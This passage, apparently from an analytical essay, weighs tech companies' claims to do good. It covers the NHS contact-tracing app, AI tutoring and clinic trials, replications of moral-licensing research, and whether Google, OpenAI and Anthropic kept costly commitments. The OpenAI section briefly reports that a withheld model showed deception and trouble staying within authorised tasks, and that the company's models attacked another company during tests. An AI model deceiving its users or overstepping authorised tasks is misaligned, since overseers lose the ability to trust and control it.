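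The researchers also compared neighbouring areas that were similar except that more people in one of them used the NHS COVID-19 app. Areas with more users had fewer cases, and from this difference they estimated that the app had prevented 594,000 cases, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000. SPS, the health service's pharmacy advisers, noted that the modelling gave a more conservative figure. The estimate from the comparison could be too high if people who install such an app are also more careful in other ways, and some of the researchers had worked on the app. But the two methods have different weaknesses, and both suggest a large benefit. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, a later study of the app's first year, estimated that it prevented about 9,600 deaths, with a range of 4,600 to 13,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how many people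 followed the instructions in the alerts.

The people who followed the alerts bore much of the burden. About 1.6 million of the alerts in those first months went to people who did not go on to test positive, or between three and six for each case prevented. *Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App* describes users who lost income because a mistaken alert made them isolate for ten days. Unlike an office worker, a cleaner could not work from home during that time. Until December 2020, people told to isolate only by the app could not claim the £500 that the government paid to others on low incomes.

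The contact-tracing app suited its task much better than the laptops did theirs. Everyone agreed on what it was for, and health officials had been tracing contacts for over a century. The app also depended on testing centres and on people's willingness to stay at home. Apple and Google deserve some of the credit, but they had no business model to protect, since neither sold the alerts or the data.

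### AI in schools and clinics

Cueto and colleagues suggest that AI could make classroom technology more useful by adapting lessons to each pupil. A field experiment published in 2025 by Hamsa Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania and her colleagues shows how much this depends on the design. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school practised maths in three groups. One group had only books and notes. Another could use a version of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, set up like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had a tutor built on the same model, with hints written by teachers and instructions not to give away the answer.

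During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those with books alone, and students with the tutor scored 127 percent higher. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17 percent worse than those who had practiced with books alone, apparently because they had been asking the chatbot for answers. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those with books alone.

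A company could truthfully advertise the practice scores, but a parent would care more about the exam. The harm came from copying answers, so better models won't necessarily remove it. GPT-4 got many of the problems wrong, and students would be even more tempted to copy from a model that got them all right. However, the experiment covered only a few lessons, and students might learn more from a tutor they used for a whole year.

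In a larger study in Nairobi in 2025, Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics, worked with OpenAI to test a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns the clinician if something looks wrong. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, with the tool switched on for some clinicians and off for others. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

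That is a substantial improvement in a place that needs it, but the study did not establish that the patients were healthier. About 4 percent in each group said they did not feel better, and the small difference in favour of the tool could have been due to chance. OpenAI supplied the model and helped to run the study, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Clinicians also made the final decisions, so the results show little about what happens when a patient asks a chatbot without seeing a clinician.

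Penda's clinicians ignored many of the software's warnings at first. Its managers trained them, appointed colleagues to encourage them and tracked how they responded, which is the kind of support the Peruvian programme had largely failed to provide. A clinic that buys the same software but skips that work may get much less from it.

### Who gains and who pays

A company's contribution is the difference between its product and the one people would otherwise have used, plus any improvement in other products caused by its competition. Adding up the benefits and harms of its products doesn't measure this, and neither do the valuations in dollars. If people would want $17,530 a year to live without any search engine, that is the value of all search engines together. Without Google, most people would use Bing with little inconvenience. Apple and Google's contribution to the contact-tracing app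 was larger in this sense, because only they could change how their phones detected one another.

Measuring value in dollars also gives more weight to richer people. If a banker wants $500 to give up an app for a month and a farm worker in Bihar would take $5, the banker counts as much in the total as a hundred such farm workers, even if the farm workers rely on the app more.

Even an accurate total of a product's benefits and harms doesn't show who is worse off. If a product makes 1,000 people $10 better off and ten people $600 worse off, the sum is a gain of $4,000. That sum doesn't settle whether the ten should bear the loss, which also depends on whether they agreed to it, whether anyone compensates them and whether the company could have avoided it. In the large deactivation trials, the benefit of leaving Instagram seemed to be mostly among women under 25, and the benefit of leaving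 Facebook mostly among people over 35. Meta owns both, but the pleasure other people get from its products doesn't help a 20-year-old who would be happier without Instagram.

Governments rarely have to decide whether a whole company should exist, so they can manage without knowing its total effect. Bursztyn and colleagues recommend looking at the features that make life worse for people who don't use a product. One of their examples is the iPhone, which shows messages from other iPhones in blue and messages from Android phones in green, so teenagers can see at once who doesn't have an iPhone. A regulator could ask Apple to change the colour without judging whether the iPhone has been good for the world.

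## Whether thinking oneself good leads to worse conduct

The people who run even a useful product have many chances to do harm, and some critics think they take more of those chances because they believe they are doing good. Imagine an executive at a video app who must decide whether to keep sending notifications to 13-year-olds after midnight. Stopping the notifications would cost 2 percent of revenue. If she thinks of the company as an ordinary business, she will see that she is trading children's sleep for money, and she may be ashamed to do it. But she may barely notice the trade if she is certain that the company exists to bring people together and she approved free lessons for schools last week.

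The charge is most serious when it concerns honest people. An executive may lie to nobody and be partly right that her company does good, yet that belief can make the company's harms count for less in her mind. Google's founders told investors that their wish to do good was a reason to leave them in control, but if the critics are right, it was a reason to watch them more closely. The problem would be particularly serious for frontier AI companies, because their case for building dangerous systems depends on being more careful than their rivals, and a company that relaxed because it felt careful would lose that advantage.

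Psychologists have studied moral licensing for about 25 years, mostly in short experiments with students and online volunteers.

### The first experiments

*Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two of the founding experiments, which Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published in 2001. In the first, participants judged five statements about women. One group read blatantly sexist versions, such as that most women are better off at home with the children. The other group read milder versions about "some women", which were harder to reject. Everyone then imagined hiring a representative for a small cement company, a job that involved visiting building sites and bargaining hard, and said whether it suited a man or a woman better. Men who had just had the chance to reject blatant sexism favoured a man more than men who had read the milder statements, with a large effect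 size of 0.87. Among women, the effect size was only 0.10.

In the second experiment, Princeton students chose one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. One applicant had the best grades and came from the most prestigious college. For some students this applicant was a white woman or a Black man, and for others he was a white man, like the other four. Most students picked the strongest applicant. They then considered either the cement job or a job in a police force whose officers were hostile to Black colleagues. Students who had been able to choose a woman were more willing to say that the cement job suited a man, and those who had been able to choose a Black man were more willing to say that the police job suited a white person. Their first choice was weak evidence of their attitudes, since one applicant was plainly the best, but it seemed to free them to express a preference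 that might look prejudiced.

Other researchers soon reported similar results, which Merritt, Effron and Monin reviewed in *Moral Self-Licensing* (2010). In one experiment, people who shopped from a mostly "green" selection of products later cheated more and took more money than they had won. In another, people who imagined helping a fellow student for a few hours gave less of their pay to charity. In a third, people who first estimated how likely they would be to give blood in an ideal world then gave much lower estimates for the real one. If imagining good deeds or stating ideal intentions is enough, writing a mission statement could make a founder feel free to behave worse before his company has helped anybody.

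### Credits and credentials

Merritt and colleagues distinguish two ways in which licensing could work. In the first, people earn moral credits through good deeds and use them to offset bad ones. The executive would know that midnight notifications are bad for children, but would feel that the free lessons made up for them. In the second, good deeds serve as moral credentials, which change how people interpret what they do next. The executive would reason that a company so devoted to children could not be exploiting them, so the notifications must be helping friends stay in touch.

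People who use up moral credits should feel a little worse about themselves afterwards, whereas those who rely on moral credentials, which don't run out, see nothing to feel bad about. Merritt and colleagues expect credentials to matter most when the good and bad acts are of the same kind and the bad one is open to interpretation. Credits could also offset an act of a different kind, such as tax evasion by a generous donor.

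Credentials are a greater worry than credits in a technology company, because so many of its decisions are open to interpretation. Credits would excuse only a limited amount of harm. The Google employees Turner met reasoned that whatever was good for Google was good for people, a credential that could make almost any new use of data seem acceptable.

Other people can also grant a moral licence by excusing someone's conduct because of their past good deeds. Daniel Effron and Monin asked participants to judge an executive who had promoted five white employees and passed over two Black ones. Participants condemned him less if they knew he had a good moral record. The record didn't help when he had previously worked to recruit minorities but openly disparaged Black managers, because he then looked like a hypocrite. In a separate study, a white speaker said he wasn't racist before making an offensive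 remark. The disclaimer made him seem slightly less racist to white participants but more racist to Black participants. So a good reputation may protect a company best when the harm is debatable and falls on someone other than the person judging.

### When researchers repeated the experiments

An early study used a task close to a business decision. In 2009 Sonya Sachdeva and two colleagues asked people to write a short story about themselves using nine words that were all flattering, all unflattering or all neutral. The participants then imagined managing a factory in an industry where all the manufacturers had agreed to run expensive pollution filters 60 percent of the time, and decided how long to run their own. Those who had used flattering words chose to run the filters less than those who had used neutral ones, with an effect size of about 0.6. But each group had only 14 to 17 people,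 far too few for a reliable estimate.

Irene Blanken and three colleagues repeated this work with 105 and then 150 Dutch students, and with 940 Americans online. They report in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014) that people who wrote about their virtues were no less generous and ran the filters no less than people who wrote with neutral words. About half the participants had not followed the instruction to write about themselves, but excluding them did not produce the effect either. When the researchers combined their results with Sachdeva's, the average effect was 0.07, which they could not distinguish from zero.

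A year later, Blanken and two of those colleagues published a meta-analysis, which combined the results of 91 earlier studies. The average licensing effect was 0.31 standard deviations. That would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of bad behaviour to about the 62nd, which would matter if it happened to people who run large companies.

Researchers are more likely to publish an experiment that worked, which can inflate the average effect across published studies. Kuper and Bott (2019) tried to correct for this in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* The 76 results they used, taken from a later and larger collection, had an average effect of 0.27 before correction.

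Their first method starts from the fact that a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. If small studies with weak results stay in the drawer, the published small studies will show larger effects than the big ones. Kuper and Bott drew a line through the results:

predicted effect = −0.05 + 1.36 × standard error

The standard error measures how imprecise a study is. For a study of about 45 people it is roughly 0.3, so the line predicts an effect of 0.36. For a study of about 400 people it is roughly 0.1, and the predicted effect is 0.09. The corrected estimate is the line's prediction for a perfectly precise study, which would have a standard error of zero. That prediction is −0.05, or practically nothing.

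Their second method estimates how much less likely a result is to be published if it isn't statistically significant, then works out what the average would be if every result had been published, which gave 0.18. The first method can correct too much, and the second too little, for instance if researchers also publish results that only just miss significance. When Kuper and Bott allowed for such near misses, a check they had not planned in advance, the second estimate fell to about 0.05 or less. They concluded that the average effect is very small and could not rule out that it is zero.

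Large replications of Monin and Miller's work support the same conclusion. A group of laboratories repeated the first experiment with 3,134 people and found an effect of 0.15, about a sixth of the original effect among men. Xiao and colleagues repeated the second experiment online with 932 Americans. The chance to choose a Black applicant made almost no difference to what people said about the police job. The chance to choose a woman made people less inclined to want a man for the cement job, by about 0.4, which is the opposite of a licensing effect.

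For *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) chose studies at random from the published literature, so that critics could not say they had picked weak experiments to repeat, and ran each again with two and a half times as many people. Of the original findings, 73 percent had shown licensing. Of the 25 repeated findings, two showed licensing (one of them only marginally), five showed people being consistent, and 18 showed no effect. The typical original study was so small that it had an 11 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size found in its replication.

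The clearer of the two successes concerns the technology business: people reported less of their income for tax after earning it on an online platform with a social purpose. Critics would expect such a result, but one success in 25 attempts could easily be luck.

### Why an audience matters

Donnelly and colleagues ran all their replications online, where nobody watches the participants. This matters because a good deed might make people more willing to do a bad one for either of two reasons. It may convince them that they are good, in which case the effect depends on self-image and should occur even in private. Or it may convince others that they are good, so they can behave a little worse without losing their reputation.

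Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) compared these explanations in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, a meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 people. Two coders sorted the experiments by whether anyone could see what participants did. A person alone at a computer counted as unobserved, and one who answered the experimenter directly counted as observed. Before correction for publication bias, the licensing effect was 0.13 when nobody was watching, 0.27 when other people were merely in the room and 0.65 when somebody was watching. After correction, the first two effects fell to about zero (−0.01 for unobserved people) and the third was still 0.51.

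The results fit an explanation based on reputation much better than one based on self-image. If licensing worked through self-image, an audience should make little difference, since people know about their own good deeds whether or not anyone saw them. The results would also explain why so many online replications failed. Rotella and colleagues suggest that a good reputation is harder to earn than to keep, so people who have earned one can relax slightly, but not enough to commit a serious crime.

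The evidence for this is limited, despite the total of 21,770. Only 11 results, from 546 people, came from experiments in which someone was clearly watching, and the corrected estimate of 0.51 could be anywhere from 0 to 0.79. Those experiments may also have differed from the others in ways nobody recorded. Some studies also conflict, with one finding licensing only when people did both the good deed and the later one in public, and another finding it only when the bad act was private.

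Merritt and colleagues argued that self-image plays a part, because Monin and Miller's third experiment found licensing even when the audience for the dubious choice did not know about the earlier good one. The result Kuper and Bott took from that experiment came from 21 people. Rotella and colleagues accept that self-image may still matter when something prompts people to think about it, but call the evidence on that point inconclusive.

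If reputation drives licensing, critics need to change their charge against technology leaders. The danger would come from public admiration, which lets a founder do questionable things openly because people give him the benefit of the doubt. His private certainty that he is good would not by itself make him behave worse. Harm that a company hides would not get the benefit of the doubt, because the public doesn't know about it. Licensing should also have been strongest before the techlash, when the companies had more goodwill, and weaker since.

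### When people stay consistent

Defenders of company missions can cite other research, in which doing good leads people to do more good. In a 1975 experiment, children whom adults repeatedly described as tidy littered less than children whom adults told to be tidy. Employees who see themselves as caring about users might likewise try to live up to that description.

*Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016) reviews when each pattern occurs. People tend to stay consistent when they think abstractly about how an action expresses their values, and to treat past good deeds as permission to behave worse when they think concretely about what they have accomplished. On this account, a company's conduct should improve if it treats a mission such as making the world more connected as a commitment, but could worsen if it tallies its progress, for example in an annual report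 on how many schools it has connected.

The theory has little support when researchers pool the experiments. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) combined 217 results from 31,242 people. Prompts that made people think about their identity or values had an average effect of −0.06, where a negative number means consistency. Prompts about particular acts had an average effect of 0.04. Neither figure, nor the gap between them, differed reliably from zero.

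Ferguson and colleagues found two patterns that give critics some support. Licensing was reliable when the later act was something bad, such as cheating (an effect of 0.25), but absent when it was something good that people could fail to do, such as giving to charity. Critics of technology companies mostly complain about harm, so the first case is the relevant one. Good deeds that people only imagined or promised also led to licensing (0.17), whereas those they had actually done led to consistency (−0.16).

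Much of the second pattern comes from research on the "foot in the door" effect, in which people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. Those studies always begin with a real act and end with a request for help, so they shift the average result for real acts towards consistency. Still, a mission statement resembles a promised good deed more than a completed one, so a company whose good works are mostly in the future would have less reason to expect its mission to keep it honest.

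### Workers and large companies

Several researchers have tested moral licensing outside the laboratory, in paid work. List and Momeni (2021) hired more than 3,000 workers for the field experiment in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*. When the employer introduced corporate social responsibility, the number of workers who shirked their main duty rose by about 20 percent. Based on additional versions of the experiment, List and Momeni attributed the increase to moral licensing.

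Vanessa Burbano and Bennett Chiles found nearly the opposite in an experiment published in 2022. Online workers who learned about their employer's social responsibility misreported their work less. The results may conflict partly because the two teams measured different kinds of misconduct. A worker who does a job carelessly can tell herself that the instructions were vague, but one who reports work she never did has to lie. The workers may also have interpreted the messages differently. They could take news of a charitable gift to mean that enough good has been done for one day, but read a statement of their employer's values as a warning about how it expects them to behave. Neither experiment shows which explanation is correct.

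Both experiments study low-ranking workers who cheat their employer, whereas critics of technology companies worry about leaders who harm outsiders. List and Momeni's result counts somewhat against Nachtwey and Seidl's view that a mission makes employees work harder, though someone hired for a short task has less reason to care about a mission than an engineer with a career at Google.

A 2013 study by Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong, which followed 49 Fortune 500 companies, came closer to the critics' question. Companies that had done more for society went on to treat employees, customers or other groups less responsibly, and the link was stronger where the chief executive made a public show of being moral. This fits the finding about observation, since such executives have presumably built a reputation they can draw on.

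But Ormiston and Wong could not randomly assign good works to companies. A growing company may give more to charity and also get into more trouble because it is doing more of everything. A chief executive who expects a scandal may start giving in advance, so the coming misconduct would cause the good works. Using 15 years of data on nearly 3,000 public companies, Matthew Kotchen and Jon Moon reported in 2012 that companies that behave badly also do more good, apparently to make up for it. With only 49 companies, Ormiston and Wong could do little to separate these possibilities.

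### What else could explain the conduct

The participants in these experiments did one small good deed and faced one small temptation a few minutes later. A technology founder, by contrast, may hear for twenty years that he is changing the world, and his decisions pass through lawyers, managers and a board. Ferguson and colleagues left out decisions by organisations and experiments in which the second act came in a later session, so their averages don't cover a company's conduct over years. Nobody has measured whether licensing fades within an hour or builds up over a career.

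A self-declared force for good may also behave badly for simpler reasons. The executive with the midnight notifications might leave them on for any of four reasons, and each requires a different remedy.

| Explanation | Why she leaves the notifications on | What might change her decision |
|---|---|---|
| Moral licensing | The company's good record makes the harm seem excusable | Keeping the record out of the discussion |
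| Motivated reasoning | She would like the revenue, so she finds arguments that the children benefit | Giving the decision to someone who gains nothing from it |
| Plain incentives | She knows it is harmful, but it pays | A fine larger than the lost revenue |
| Ends that justify means | The company needs the money for a goal she thinks matters more | A rule that allows no exceptions for good causes |

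Motivated reasoning means reaching the conclusion one wants and then finding arguments for it. It does not require an earlier good deed, so a tobacco executive can do it as easily as a founder with a mission, though the mission supplies better arguments. Incentives are an even simpler explanation. If companies without a mission send just as many notifications at midnight, the executive's belief in her company is probably not why it sends them.

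The argument that ends justify means is easy to confuse with licensing, but it appeals to future good rather than past good. In his 2016 memo, Bosworth argued that connecting people was so valuable that the harm was worth accepting, not that Facebook had earned the right to do harm. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he would give away most of his fortune, is a clearer case. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm, testified that he did not think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" held up if one cared only about the greatest good for the greatest number. If she was right, he thought the good he might do later could justify what he did now, not that his past generosity had earned him an exception.

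This kind of reasoning may be a greater danger than licensing for companies with very large ambitions. The moral credit from past good deeds is limited, but a goal such as preventing human extinction can outweigh almost any harm. The reasoning can also be correct, as it is when a surgeon cuts into a patient, so outsiders have to examine the particular claim. Licensing doesn't give the executive a similar justification, because last week's free lessons don't help a child who is awake tonight.

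### A test that would work

Nobody appears to have tested moral licensing directly on technology companies or their leaders. A large company could test it in its own product reviews. Researchers would write a proposal for a new feature that contains five risks to users. Before employees reviewed the proposal, they would be randomly assigned to read an account of the good the company had already done, a statement of its purpose, or neutral notes on the review process. If moral licensing occurs, the first group should find fewer of the risks or approve the feature despite them. If thinking about values keeps people consistent, the second group should do at least as well as the third.

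The researchers would also ask employees how serious each risk was. Those relying on credits should rate the risks as highly as everyone else but approve the feature anyway, while those relying on credentials should see less harm in it. Telling half of the employees in each group that colleagues would read their answers would help to separate the effects of concern for reputation from those of self-image. Running the same test at a bank or a supermarket chain would show whether technology companies are unusual.

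Such a test would need about 340 people in each of two groups for a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, and about 1,350 in each if the effect were half that size. The audience comparison would need even more. The largest companies have enough engineers, but they would have to agree to publish the result whatever it was.

There are too few chief executives for a lottery, so researchers would have to look for something close to one. Suppose a magazine lists the 100 most ethical companies each year. The companies ranked 95th and 105th are probably much alike, but only one gets the praise. If, over many years of rankings, companies just inside the list went on to break more rules than those just outside it, the praise would be a likely cause. Praise may attract journalists who uncover more misconduct, so researchers should count only violations that regulators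 find in routine inspections.

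## Whether company missions hold when they cost money

Experiments on students and online workers are only weak evidence of what a large company will do. The company's own record is better evidence, particularly its decisions about profitable things its mission forbids, because only then does the mission make a difference. Facebook, for example, gave up nothing in 2012 by promising to connect people. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, as saying that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly".

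A decision tests a company's mission only if its leaders expected it to cost money. Suppose a company turns down a $200 million contract because its leaders expect admirers to buy $300 million more of its products. The mission may have had nothing to do with that decision. If they expected to lose the $200 million, they kept to the mission, even if the refusal unexpectedly won enough customers to make the company richer.

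### Google's promise not to build weapons

In 2017 Google began supplying AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking Pichai to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the next month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google then confirmed it would not renew the contract. According to AP, it published AI principles days later.

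In those principles, Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions. But it said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

The promise cost Google little at first. Emails published by The Intercept in 2018 showed that Google executives expected Maven to eventually bring in as much as $250 million a year, or about 0.2 percent of the company's revenue. That October Google also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked some of the security certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

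Google removed the promises on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) quotes the new wording, which commits Google to "appropriate human oversight" and to respecting widely accepted principles of international law. In a blog post explaining the change, James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, described a "global competition" for leadership in AI, according to Fortune's *Google's AI views evolve in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape* (2025). Another Fortune report (2025) quotes their view that "democracies should lead in AI development". The privacy group EPIC, in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), called the change a broken promise.

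Hassabis and Manyika may well have believed what they wrote. Karp and Zamiska make the same argument, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made it more persuasive since 2018. But keeping the promise had also become more expensive. In 2024 OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses and Meta opened its models to American defence agencies, so Google was leaving a growing market to its rivals. Employees had lost much of their power too. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 workers after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

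### OpenAI's limits on profit

When OpenAI's founders announced their non-profit in December 2015, they said its research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By 2019 they needed more money than donors would give, so they set up a subsidiary that could take investment but capped investors' returns. The earliest investors could receive up to 100 times their money, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment. The non-profit would get anything beyond the caps.

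In December 2024 OpenAI said that it needed to raise more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares. It proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it agreed in May 2025 to leave the non-profit in control. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation that October. The restructuring removed the caps on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 percent, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and the right to appoint the company's directors.

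Whether the public lost when OpenAI dropped its caps on investors' returns depends on how big the company becomes. If it does only fairly well, investors would never have reached the caps, and the foundation is better off with a quarter of the shares. The caps would have mattered if OpenAI went on to build AGI and earn a large part of the world's income, which is the outcome its founders had in mind when they wrote them. OpenAI dropped the caps before they had cost investors anything, because new investors could see how much money they might have to give up.

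The attorneys general also obtained two concessions in return for not objecting. Directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security, and a committee of the foundation can stop a model's release.

Eleven months later OpenAI did hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September 2026 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

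This set OpenAI back at least several weeks in a market where rivals release new models every month or two. But businesses don't want to buy a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI's models had already attacked another company during tests that summer. A purely commercial firm might have made the same choice, just as carmakers delay cars with faulty brakes. It would be stronger evidence of OpenAI's commitment to its mission if the company withheld a model that endangered other people even though customers wanted it.

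### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a promise that could have cost it far more. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause training if its models reached a new level of dangerous ability before the matching protections were ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

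*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces an exception to Anthropic's rules through the footnotes. At first the company could loosen the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a catastrophe. From October 2024 it could loosen them if any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

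The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records other adjustments. In March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before it built models that reached the level below. On 14 May 2025 it decided that its next security standard didn't have to protect against sophisticated insiders, and it began applying the standard that month. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model and that the threats in question mostly didn't involve theft. That may be correct, but a promise does little to restrain a company that can narrow it in the month it has to be kept.

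On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise to pause. Like Amodei in January, it argued that rivals would carry on if one company stopped, and it added that the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had moved slowly. It thought some of the protections it had expected to adopt might be impossible for a company acting alone. It conceded in the policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Anthropic dropped the promise before having to keep it at great cost, as OpenAI did with its caps.

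Williams and Freund, who study AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but later came round to it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Keeping the promise and then using the exception would have given the company a reason to play down how much danger its own model added. They preferred an honest statement of what Anthropic would do. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. Both views can be right. An honest withdrawal is better than a false promise, but people had relied on the promise for more than two years when deciding how far to trust Anthropic.

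Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay a model both concern models that could automate AI research. It will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all competitors near that point have strong protections and its own are weaker. The first promise applies when waiting would cost Anthropic little, because no competitor is close behind. The second only requires Anthropic to match what its competitors already do. Neither applies when waiting would be expensive because a careless competitor is about to overtake Anthropic.

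Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it paused some training in the summer of 2026. It also pays for filters that stop its models from helping to make biological weapons, though few customers would notice if it removed them. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that these filters account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

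The Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to give up another commitment on the day the company dropped its promise to pause. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the mostly undisputed facts. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions, but it refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision.

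Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use an emergency law to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei (2026) replied on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, writing that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was "incompatible with democratic values". He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

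The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

The contract was worth $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of the roughly $14 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic had reported that month. But Anthropic told the court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation.

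Anthropic recovered some of the money. In an April order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington cited evidence that the company had gained financially from its refusal. Amodei had told staff that the public saw them as heroes and that their app was the second most popular in Apple's store. But he could not have counted on that on 26 February, and he knew what Hegseth had threatened because Hegseth had told him in person. Of the cases here, this is the best evidence that a mission restrained a company when restraint cost money.

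Anthropic also had business reasons to refuse, so this is not a pure case of principle against profit. A manufacturer has ordinary reasons to keep an unreliable product out of weapons, and Anthropic could have lost valuable staff by giving in, just as Google lost staff over Maven. The limits were also narrower than the publicity suggested, since Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations. The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see how the military used Claude. The refusal didn't keep AI out of such uses either, since OpenAI signed its own deal within hours.

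Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, but said it could not trust Anthropic. Lin noted that officials had kept negotiating with the company after calling it a danger. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted an appeal.

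On 25 September, the Washington court ruled the other way on the second designation, by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as still open in November, so the company's refusal is still costing it money.

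Amodei also says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The figure is his own, and he gave it while trying to persuade the Pentagon of the company's loyalty. But the decision fits the views on China he published in 2024.

### What the law requires of a public benefit corporation

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, which must name a specific public benefit in their charters. Anthropic's original 2021 charter referred to "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". According to the programmer Willison (2026), who read the documents, the company soon changed this to developing AI responsibly "for the long term benefit of humanity".

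Directors must balance that benefit, shareholders' interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The law doesn't tell them how much weight to give each. They meet their duty if they are well informed, have no personal conflict of interest and don't make a decision that no person of sound judgment would approve. Suppose a model would earn $1 billion but might help criminals. The directors could hold it back to protect the public, or release it on the grounds that the revenue will pay for safety research. A court would probably accept either decision.

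Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, not customers, employees or people harmed by the product. Those who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's value of about $1.5 trillion, $2 million buys roughly one share in every 750,000, so many investment funds qualify. But a fund has little reason to sue a company for favoring profit. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but the law doesn't require an outside audit.

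The law protects directors of a public benefit corporation who want to put the mission first. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Twitter, which was not one. When Musk offered in 2022 to buy the company for far more than advisers thought it was worth, its directors had to sell, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run it. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interest against the price. The legal form therefore makes it easier to keep a promise that will lose the company money, but a company that breaks its promise faces very little penalty.

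### Who controls Anthropic

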